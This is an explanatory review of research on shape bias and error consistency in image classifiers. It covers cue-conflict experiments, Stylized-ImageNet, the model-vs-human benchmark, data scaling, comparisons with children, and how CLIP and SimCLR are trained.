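# How data scale and training objective affect shape bias and error consistency in vision models, and what follows for language models

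## What do shape bias and error consistency measure?

Shape bias and error consistency measure how closely the decisions of an image classifier, a program that names the category of a picture (such as "cat" or "truck"), resemble a person's. To measure shape bias, researchers use pictures in which the object's outline belongs to one category and its surface to another, and count how often the classifier's answer follows the outline. Error consistency measures how much two observers, each a person or a machine, make mistakes on the same pictures. Researchers need both measures because good classifiers and people now have about the same accuracy, or share of right answers, on ordinary photographs, but may reach their answers in very different ways. Much of the research that uses these measures asks what makes a classifier's decisions more like a person's, and in particular whether it takes more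 training images or a different training task.

### ImageNet and its shortcuts

The classifiers in the early studies learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. But *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to the smaller 2012 edition of a competition benchmark, with 1,000 categories and well over a million images. The organisers took the photographs from Flickr and other search engines, had crowd workers check them, and gave each photograph exactly one label. No category contains another. The selection is rather uneven, with 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

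The usual model is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes small learned filters over the image in successive layers. It outputs a score for every category, and training adjusts the filters to raise the score of the correct label. The label is the only supervision. A photograph labeled "tench" (a large fish) comes with no indication of which pixels make it a tench, so the network can use any regularity that accompanies the label.

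A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when an incidental pattern in that data is gone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned a rule about location. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the data marks shape as the intended rule, and testing on more pictures from the same source can't show which one the network learned.

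Real cases are similar. A classifier that is good at recognizing cows can miss one on a beach because it learned to rely on grass as a sign of a cow. One pneumonia detector did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues also list a language model that appeared to reason but fell to chance performance when the superficial correlations in its dataset were removed.

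For ImageNet, the obvious candidate is texture. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a network that has no access to overall shape. It scores each small square of the image separately for every category and then averages the scores, so the positions of the squares make no difference. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, in images of 224 by 224, the correct label was among BagNet's top five guesses 80.5% of the time, about the level of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network used in nearly all of this research, reaches 92.9%, so it gains only about five points over the larger-square BagNet from having the whole image available.

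The squares that counted most for "tench" often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people like to hold up the fish they have caught in photos.

Even though local patterns are enough to classify images, ordinary networks might not rely on them. Brendel and Bethge had some evidence that they do. When they scrambled images in a way that kept local patterns but destroyed the global shape, the accuracy of VGG-16, another standard network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognize. But the scrambling method doesn't work for ResNets, and the deeper networks turned out to be more sensitive to how distant parts of an image combine. A more direct test needed images in which shape and texture conflict.

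### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues ran that test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019). They used 16 everyday categories, from airplane to truck, and collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category, and 48 pictures of pure texture, three per category. The texture pictures for elephants showed patches of skin. Bottles and many other man-made objects have no skin, so their texture pictures were filled with copies of the object.

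The researchers then combined photographs with textures using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the local patterns of another while keeping its layout. This produces cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The researchers made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture category, 1,280 in all. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture categories match, which leaves 1,200. The researchers used only source photographs and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly, so the networks could use each cue on its own.

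Ten of the study's 97 participants took part in this experiment. Each trial showed a fixation square for 300 ms, an image for 200 ms, and then visual noise for 200 ms. (The main text gives 300 ms for the image, but only the appendix's figure of 200 ms adds up to the stated length of a trial.) The noise limits feedback processing in the human visual system, which makes the comparison fairer with networks that process an image in a single forward pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions gave no hint about shape or texture and stressed that no answer was right or wrong. The networks got the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 outputs onto the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

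An answer can match the shape, the texture, or neither. Shape bias leaves out the answers that match neither:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a model gives the shape category on 300 of the 1,200 images, the texture category on 600, and another category on the remaining 300. Its shape bias is 300/900, or 33%. A model with 30 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 1,110 other answers would also get 33%.

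The human observers had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. The networks' low scores contradicted a common view at the time that CNNs recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into shapes.

The human figure is easy to misread as an accuracy. Style transfer between randomly chosen pairs of images produces some unclear pictures, and people got many of them wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) later reanalysed the same responses, and by its figures the ten observers named the shape correctly in about 78% of images on average. AlexNet did so in 19% and ResNet-50 in 18%. AlexNet's higher shape bias therefore seems to come almost entirely from fewer texture answers rather than more shape answers, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different software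 versions of AlexNet. Whether a high score shows that a model recognises whole shapes is a separate question.

Several controls support the main result. Ten other observers who were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. Ten more who were told to go by shape responded almost exactly like the neutral group. The texture bias also appeared in a very deep network, a very wide one and a very compact one, and in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different large collection of photographs. However, when the researchers produced the conflict more crudely, by filling an object's silhouette with a texture, people still went by shape but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret, because filled silhouettes don't separate shape from texture cleanly. Still, the size of the gap between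 people and networks depends to some extent on how the images are made.

The reliance on texture could come from the architecture, since a convolutional filter only covers a small neighbourhood at a time, or from the data. To find out which, the researchers kept ResNet-50 and changed the images. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a set of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. Repainting mostly preserves the objects' shapes, but their textures no longer predict the label. The researchers used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one behind the cue-conflict images, so that the outcome would not depend on a single method.

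As intended, local patterns were not enough to classify Stylized-ImageNet images accurately. A BagNet with squares of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-five accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on it. ResNet-50 reached 79.0% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%.

This comparison changed only which cues predicted the label, and kept the architecture, labels, number of images and training objective the same. It shows that a CNN can classify by shape, but that training on ImageNet does little to encourage this. The learned features also transferred much better from Stylized-ImageNet to ImageNet than in the other direction. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet got 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the one trained on ImageNet got 16.4% on the stylised ones.

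Geirhos and colleagues also concluded that shape bias makes a network more robust, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. The retrained ResNet-50 beat the original and approached human accuracy on photographs with added noise, low contrast and several other distortions absent from its training data, with blur as the exception. But on ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 corruptions, the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone had an average error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on both Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet lowered the score to 69.3. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone was the most shape-biased, so one would expect it to have done best if shape bias itself made networks robust.

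### Counting shared errors

A network with a shape bias of 81% follows shape, as people do, on most of the images it classifies by either shape or texture. It might still misclassify different images than people do. Neither comparing accuracies nor counting how often two observers agree will reveal this. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) note that two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never make the same mistake.

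Error consistency corrects for this. It starts from two records of right and wrong answers to the same images. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right, or both be wrong, on a share of the images equal to

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

This is the expected agreement. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which they actually were both right or both wrong. Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and medical researchers have long used to compare human raters:

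$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Take a model with an accuracy of 80% and a person with an accuracy of 90%. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they in fact agree on 80% of the images, kappa is 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. In other words, they have covered a bit less than a quarter of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and a negative value means that the two tend to fail on *different* images. (Unequal accuracies keep kappa below 1; in this example it can't exceed 0.62.)

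Error consistency takes into account only whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and the model mistakes it for an oven, that counts as agreement. Shared errors are therefore a necessary but not sufficient condition for two observers to be using the same strategy, and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann claim only that they are necessary.

Their 2020 study introduced the measure to this field. It compared sixteen standard CNNs, all trained on ImageNet, with human observers. The human data were existing responses to the cue-conflict images, line drawings and black silhouettes, from ten observers per image type, and responses from two observers to ordinary ImageNet photographs. On cue-conflict images, the study counted only the shape category as correct.

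People agreed with one another well beyond chance. On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa between two people was .331. This kind of average serves as the human ceiling, the level a model would have to reach to pass for another human observer. Kappa between networks and people was close to zero on cue-conflict images and line drawings, and networks with better ImageNet accuracy did no better than the old ones. As ImageNet accuracy increased, kappa between networks and people rose on silhouettes and fell on ordinary photographs, though the photograph result is weak evidence because it comes from only two observers.

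The networks agreed with each other even more than people did. The highest kappa, .793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which connect their layers differently and differ nearly sevenfold in depth.

The most telling comparison in the study is between CORnet-S, a network whose design borrows from the brain, and ResNet-50, a plain feedforward network. CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning that signals pass through some of its stages repeatedly. It had done very well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models largely by how well their internal activity predicts the firing of neurons in primates. Its developers had called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the part of the brain that handles object recognition. On the cue-conflict images, its kappa with people was .066, compared with .068 for ResNet-50 and .080 for AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Its kappa with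 ResNet-50 was .711. Recurrence and a good match to neurons therefore didn't give CORnet-S a more human pattern of errors on these images.

Changing the training images did help. In a supplement, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared networks trained on different amounts of Stylized-ImageNet. They mention three such networks but list four pairs of values. The fourth network is presumably the ordinary ResNet-50, whose value of .068 is in the list.

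| Shape bias | Kappa with humans, cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | .066 |
| 21.4% | .068 |
| 34.7% | .098 |
| 81.4% | .195 |

Shape bias and error consistency rise together across these four networks, but at different rates. The rise in shape bias from 21.4% to 81.4% closes about four fifths of the gap to the human value of 95.9%, while the matching rise in kappa, from .068 to .195, closes a little under half of the gap to .331. Four networks tested on one set of images can't establish a general law, and some connection was expected because shape counts as the right answer on these images. Still, the network that relied mostly on shape, as humans do, often made errors on different images than humans did.

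The same retraining also helps explain why networks agree so much with one another. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues reasoned that if the cause is shared shortcuts in the training data, two architectures trained on the same images should share more errors than one architecture trained on two different sets. On line drawings, the kappa between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, was .68. Between that ResNet-50 and one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, it was .10. The pattern held on cue-conflict images (.59 against .27) but nearly vanished on silhouettes (.71 against .67), so the explanation is plausible but not settled. Their study also introduced model-vs-human, which became the standard benchmark for later work. It contains 17 sets of sketches, silhouettes, and noisy or otherwise altered images, with 85,120 responses from 90 people. A model's average accuracy on these images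 is called its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy because its training set was not built to cover them.

### Why the two measures can come apart

Shape bias records which cue wins when two compete. Error consistency records which images fail. Nothing in the arithmetic ties one to the other.

If two observers each give 800 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 200 other answers on the 1,200 cue-conflict images, both have a shape bias of 80% and both get 400 images wrong. If they miss the same 400, kappa is 1. If they have no misses in common, they agree only on the 400 images that both get right. That is a third of the total, compared with the five ninths expected if their errors were unrelated, so kappa is −0.5.

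Observers with perfect error consistency can also differ in shape bias. If both observers miss the same 400 images, but one always names the texture and the other always names some third category, kappa is 1 while their shape biases are 67% and 100%. Shape bias is undefined for noisy or blurred photographs that show only one category, but error consistency still applies because answers can be right or wrong.

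## What does training on more images change?

More training images make a classifier much better at recognising distorted pictures, and the largest models trained this way have a shape bias close to a person's. Error consistency has improved far less, and mostly on certain kinds of picture. Much of the evidence comes from a 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which introduced the model-vs-human benchmark and tested people and 52 models on the same 17 sets of images.

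### The 2021 comparison

Five of the sets each apply a single manipulation: sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The other twelve degrade ordinary photographs, most of them at several strengths, with changes such as noise, blur, rotation, and reduced contrast. Human accuracies for these twelve already existed, but the earlier experiment had shown different images to different people, so nobody could compute error consistency from them. Geirhos and colleagues tested the twelve sets again with four observers per set and showed all four the same images.

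The benchmark's human data come from only four to ten people per set. Each person gave between 160 and 1,280 answers in a darkened laboratory with carefully controlled timing, which the researchers preferred to a larger and noisier online sample. As in the cue-conflict experiment, observers saw each image for only 200 ms before choosing one of 16 categories. They might have done better with more time, so "better than human" on this benchmark means better than people who saw each image only briefly.

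The baseline consists of 24 of the 52 models, all standard CNNs trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Nine others are also CNNs trained to predict labels, but on far more images. BiT-M ("Big Transfer") used 14 million, Noisy Student 300 million, and SWSL ("semi-weakly supervised learning") 940 million. Noisy Student's labels came from another network. The remaining 19 differ from the baseline in architecture or training objective.

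The study averages each model's accuracy and kappa over the 17 sets. It leaves out undistorted images and any distortion so strong that people got fewer than one in five images right.

| Model | Training images | OOD accuracy | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | .208 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4% | .240 |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | .211 |
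| ResNet-101 | 1.3 million | 58.3% | .192 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67.2% | .252 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1.3 million | 59.4% | .182 |
| SWSL, ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | .237 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | .169 |

The designs don't match perfectly (BiT-M uses a modified ResNet, and SWSL's ResNeXt-101 is wider than the ordinary one), but the accuracy result doesn't depend on these differences. All nine data-rich CNNs were more accurate than the best of the 24 baseline CNNs, which reached 62.1%. Noisy Student also beat people by a wide margin. The human average is below 73.3%, because Geirhos and colleagues report that a model with that score exceeded it.

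Increasing ResNet-50's training set from 1.3 million to 14 million images raised its accuracy by 9.5 points. A further 67-fold increase, to 940 million, raised it by only 2.3 points.

Kappa varies much less consistently with the number of training images. The 24 baseline CNNs average .189, and the BiT-M models range from .204 to .252, a modest improvement. But SWSL's ResNet-50, trained on over 700 times as much data as the ordinary ResNet-50, has practically the same kappa. Noisy Student's kappa is lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's and about the same as AlexNet's (.165). The study also includes vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They were trained on either 1.3 million or 14 million images. For the biggest transformer, the larger training set raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.3% but lowered kappa from .222 to .206.

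Geirhos and colleagues fitted a regression to all 52 models and found that a training set larger than ImageNet predicted both higher accuracy and higher kappa. The kappa result may reflect something particular to the BiT-M family, since six of the twelve models the study lists with such a training set are BiT-M models.

The study plots shape bias but doesn't tabulate it. Several of the newer approaches showed more shape bias than standard CNNs, but none matched people. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) later compared BiT-M, SWSL and a still larger model with children, and found that even the youngest children relied on shape more than the networks did.

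### Where errors became more human

Of the 52 models in the table, Noisy Student has the highest observed agreement with people, at 76.4%, but only seven have a lower kappa. Two observers this accurate would agree almost that often by chance.

Unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can go, but not enough to explain a value this low. A person who is right on 70% of images and a model that is right on 83% could still reach a kappa of about .65 if the model failed only on images the person also got wrong.

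Geirhos and colleagues also found that results differ between two groups of sets, which the average over all 17 obscures. On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people are still more accurate than the models. On these five, a model's accuracy predicts its kappa almost perfectly, and training on more images improves both. SWSL and CLIP (a model trained on captioned images) were the first models known to make errors on sketches that were more like people's than like other models'.

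The other twelve sets are the repainted photographs and most of the graded distortions, such as noise, low contrast, rotation and false colours. On these sets, the best models are more accurate than people, and the more robust models have no higher kappa than the rest.

The study doesn't settle why the sets divide in this way. Part of the reason may be that once a model is more accurate than people, further improvement can lower kappa. Suppose a person misses 30 images out of 100, and a model misses 20 of the same 30. Their kappa is .74. If the model then learns to recognise ten of those 20, kappa drops to .41, even though the model still misses only images that the person misses. A model that is less accurate than people can catch up by learning images that people already get right, which raises agreement. So on the twelve sets, a low kappa partly reflects models being better than people,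 and doesn't necessarily mean that they see in a fundamentally different way.

The content of the images probably matters too, but it is at best a partial explanation of the split. Sketches, silhouettes and line drawings have little or no texture, cue-conflict images have misleading textures, and blur removes fine detail. A model can hardly improve on these images without using outlines, as people do. But the repainted photographs also have misleading textures, and they fall on the other side of the split.

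### Four billion images

The 2021 study covered models trained on up to just under a billion images. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer, on more images. It has 22 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which made it more than five times as large as any earlier vision transformer.

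The researchers trained the model on a version of JFT, a collection of about four billion images labelled semi-automatically from a hierarchy of 30,000 labels. The model learned to predict all the labels of each image and went through the collection about three times (roughly 11.5 billion image presentations). The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on ImageNet, making three versions that take images of 224, 384 and 560 pixels a side.

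The 384-pixel version of ViT-22B had a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time. Most networks score 20 to 30%, and people score 96%. ViT-22B also set three records on the model-vs-human benchmark. The 224-pixel version had the highest OOD accuracy, the 384-pixel version came closest to people's accuracies, and the 560-pixel version had the highest error consistency. All three versions share the same initial training, so how human the model looks depends on the last stage of training and the input size. A single score for "ViT-22B" would therefore be misleading.

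The result matters for the argument about shortcuts because ViT-22B learned by predicting labels, as ResNet-50 did. A high shape bias evidently doesn't require captions or any other special objective. It is harder to say what it does require, because ViT-22B has a different architecture and far more parameters than ResNet-50, and was trained on about three thousand times as many images and thirty times as many labels.

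Dehghani and colleagues can separate the effects of model size and data size only on other tasks, where they compare ViT-22B with ViT-e, a smaller model (3.9 billion parameters) trained on the same data. The larger model did better on these tasks. With both models frozen and a simple classifier trained on their features, ViT-22B was barely ahead on ImageNet (89.5% against 89.3%) but clearly ahead on ObjectNet, a harder test set of everyday objects (74.3% against 71.5%). It also judged distances in driving scenes more accurately, with a mean squared error of .021 against .024.

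"Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" compares ViT-e with ViT-L to show the effect of data. ViT-L trained on fewer images and had an error of .027 on the distance-estimation task, but it is also a much smaller network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. The tests of human alignment covered only the three ViT-22B versions, so it is unknown how much of the 87% shape bias comes from training on four billion images.

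### Robust, or familiar with the distortions?

Noise, blur and sketches were out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but they probably aren't for a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where blurred and grainy photographs are common. High accuracy on the older benchmarks could therefore mean only that the model's training data included similar distortions.

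Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to test this by inventing distortions that the web is unlikely to contain. The name refers to LAION, a public collection of web images that many models train on, and to ImageNet-C, an older set of corruptions. The researchers easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION.

LAION-C applies six new distortions, each at five strengths, to 273 photographs from each of 16 categories, which gives 131,040 images. Its distance from LAION is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, on a standard measure that compares the features a network extracts from two sets of images. The new distortions are surely less familiar than blur, though neither this distance nor the benchmark's difficulty proves that LAION contains nothing like them.

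For the human comparison, 19 students gave 600 answers each. They had 2.5 seconds to look at an image, more than ten times as long as in the 2021 study, and 2 seconds to answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five distortion strengths. The last column gives the best score among the models in Li and colleagues' main results, and the best model varies by distortion.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
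|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (tiles replaced by pictures of similar colour) | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines (image redrawn in short strokes) | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched (regions shifted sideways, colours offset) | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard (brightness changed square by square) | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes (circles, squares and stars on top) | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
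| Stickers (small patches of other photographs on top) | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

Across all six distortions, the strongest model averaged 67.5%, the best human observer 55.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024 that take both text and images, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. This is good evidence that the robustness of modern models doesn't come only from familiarity with the test distortions.

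Exposure to distortions during training can raise accuracy a lot, so it presumably still explains some of the progress on ImageNet-C and similar sets. In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer on ImageNet photographs with the LAION-C distortions, to check that the distorted images contained enough information to classify. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers.

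Nor does the size of the training set alone decide who does well. A mid-sized transformer trained on the full ImageNet collection averaged 47.1%, while one of similar size trained on the much larger LAION got 36.4%. (The LAION model cuts its images into coarser patches, which may have cost it some accuracy.)

The models outperform people most on the checkerboard and on the two distortions that cover the object with shapes or stickers. At full strength, these coverings hide over 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models then classify the image by the visible background. That would be a shortcut, like recognising cows by the grass, but here it would raise accuracy on unfamiliar images. High OOD accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using shortcuts.

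Kappa between models and people ranged from .15 to .45 in the paper's appendix (the main text gives 0 to .4). Li and colleagues note that older models had similar values on older images, and conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human. They may well be right, but the experiment can't show how large the remaining gap is. Each image has only one human answer, so kappa between two people can't be calculated and used as a ceiling. Two people might not agree much on images this hard either.

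### Scaling laws for humanlike behaviour

All these comparisons use already-trained models that differ in many ways at once. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 models to vary data and model size separately. The training sets ranged from one image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people.

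They scored each model on its behaviour and on its resemblance to the brain. The behavioural score correlates the model's confusions with those of primates on 240 images, in other words which objects each mistakes for which. The neural score measures how well the model's internal activity predicts recordings from four areas of the primate visual system. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a curve to each:

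$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06} \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

$C$ is the computation used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations. As $C$ grows, the second term of each formula shrinks towards zero, so the behavioural score approaches 1, a perfect match, while the neural score levels off at 0.48.

The behavioural score would approach a perfect 1 very slowly, though. With an exponent of −0.06, halving the remaining distance takes about 100,000 times as much computation. The limit of 1 is also an extrapolation from models mostly trained on about a million images, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

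Their results on how to allocate computation are better supported. Increasing the amount of data helped more than increasing model size. For the best overall alignment, a tenfold increase in computation should go into roughly five times as many training images and twice as many parameters. The content of the images also matters. Models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, fell below the alignment curve for ImageNet and EcoSet, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved alignment.

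Behaviour becomes steadily more human here, although kappa hardly moved on 12 of the 17 sets in the 2021 study. These results are compatible because a model can learn to confuse the same categories as people do and still misclassify different individual images. The behavioural score also rises closely with ordinary accuracy, much as kappa does on the five sets where people are ahead.

### Do people need this much data?

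If robust recognition required enormous numbers of images, young children should be bad at it and improve as they see more. Huber and colleagues tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They ran the experiment as a game with characters and rewards, showed each image for 300 ms followed by a mask, and let the children answer by pointing at a sheet of icons. One group saw photographs with black and white specks, another photographs with a smearing distortion, and a third cue-conflict images.

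The youngest group, aged 4 to 6, made more mistakes than adults even on clear pictures, but relative to that baseline, distortion hurt them hardly more than it hurt adults. Their mistakes were concentrated in particular categories. They recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, where adults recognised 97%, but did nearly as well as adults on cars and airplanes. Huber and colleagues take this to mean that young children know fewer categories but recognise the ones they know in the same way as adults.

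Comparing children with networks requires an estimate of how many images a child has seen. This estimate multiplies the time a child has been awake by how often the eyes settle on a new point, which is 2.56 times per second at ages 4 to 6. By this count, 13- to 15-year-olds have seen 779 million images. SWAG, a network trained on two passes through 3.6 billion images, was about as accurate as these teenagers on distorted pictures but needed about nine times as many image presentations. The count favors the networks because it treats every fixation as a new image, even though much of what a child looks at barely changes from one moment to the next. On the higher estimates, ResNeXt and VGG-19, which were trained only on ImageNet, had received about as much input as the 4- to 6-year-olds but were 15 to 30% less robust.

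BiT-M is the exception. If repeats don't count, its 14 million images are about as many as a six- or seven-year-old of similar robustness has seen. (The paper bases this match on one new image per waking second, but that rate would give around 100 million images by that age. Another of its estimates, one every eight seconds, fits better.) Whether repeats count also affects the comparison between networks. BiT-M was about as robust as SWSL with a small fraction of the images, but it went through them many more times, so the total number of presentations was similar. The small gain from 14 million to 940 million images in the 2021 study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that further training has stopped helping.

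Children and networks also get different kinds of input, which these counts don't measure. Toddlers see a few objects repeatedly from many angles, while a network gets millions of unrelated, labeled snapshots. The estimates therefore can't show whether children do better because of how they learn or because of what they look at.

On the cue-conflict images, the 4- to 6-year-olds had a shape bias of 88%, one percentage point higher than ViT-22B's. At the fixation rate Huber and colleagues use, a five-year-old has made roughly 200 million eye fixations, while ViT-22B's training used more than 50 times as many image presentations.

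## Do language supervision and self-supervision add anything beyond the data?

When researchers have kept the training images the same, replacing labels with captions or a self-supervised task has made little difference to robustness. Shape bias depends more on how the training images are cropped and altered than on most changes of objective. Adversarial training is an exception, since it increases both shape bias and error consistency with people, though it doesn't make models more accurate. The case for language supervision rests largely on CLIP, which had the highest error consistency with people in the 2021 comparison, for reasons researchers only partly understand.

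### How CLIP and SimCLR learn

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained both networks on batches of captioned web images so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. The loss for image $i$, the quantity that training reduces, in a batch of $N$ pairs is

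$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,u_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,u_i \cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

The product $u_i \cdot v_j$ measures how similar the two vectors are, and $\tau$ sets how much differences in similarity affect the fraction. Suppose a batch has four pairs, $\tau$ is 0.1, and an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of the other three. The fraction is then about 0.71, which is in effect the probability the model gives the right caption. Training pushes this up. CLIP applies the same loss in the other direction, from each caption to the images. Losses of this kind are called contrastive.

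CLIP can then classify images without further training. A user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP assigns each image to the category whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector.

SimCLR, a self-supervised method, uses a similar loss without any text. It makes two copies of each photograph, then randomly crops, blurs and distorts the colours of each copy. The two copies of one photograph are the matching pair, and the copies of the other photographs in the batch are the mismatches. With a batch of 4,096 photographs, the network has to find one matching copy among 8,191. The two copies usually differ in colour and framing, so the network can't rely on either to find the match.

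A self-supervised network doesn't output categories, so to test it, researchers usually freeze it and train a simple classifier on its output with ImageNet's labels. The "self-supervised" models in these comparisons have therefore had some training on labels.

CLIP and SimCLR differ from standard supervised networks in more than their training objective, so a good score for either model doesn't show that the objective produced it. CLIP learned from 400 million web images instead of 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the version in the 2021 comparison uses a vision transformer instead of a CNN. SimCLR trained on ImageNet photographs, but with stronger colour changes and blur than a supervised network normally gets.

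### Why did CLIP stand out in 2021?

CLIP's kappa with people averaged .281 over the 17 image sets. The next best model, a BiT-M network, reached .252. CLIP ranked third in OOD accuracy, at 70.8%. Geirhos and colleagues tested several possible reasons for CLIP's results.

Noisy Student had three quarters as many training images as CLIP but one of the lowest kappas in the study, so a few hundred million images don't guarantee human-like errors. The comparison shows no more than that, because the two models' labels and architectures also differed.

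Another possibility was that CLIP had better labels. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, and a network that learns from wrong labels might make odd mistakes. The researchers used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, then trained one ResNet-50 on CLIP's top answer for each image and another on the probabilities CLIP gave to every category. The second network reproduced those probabilities almost exactly, but neither was clearly more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 or made clearly more human-like errors.

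This makes label errors an unlikely explanation. It also suggests that a network can't gain CLIP's robustness just by learning to match CLIP's labels for ImageNet photographs, although ResNet-50 may have been the wrong network for this test. OpenAI also trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 as its image network, and that model did poorly on nearly all the distorted images. Training on captions with a contrastive loss therefore doesn't make every architecture robust to these distortions.

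Language supervision doesn't produce shape bias in every architecture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured a shape bias of 20.8% for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, slightly below the 22% of an ordinary ResNet-50. A large vision-transformer version of CLIP had about 60%. The ResNet result also counts against the view that data alone produces shape bias, because this network trained on CLIP's varied web images and still relied mostly on texture.

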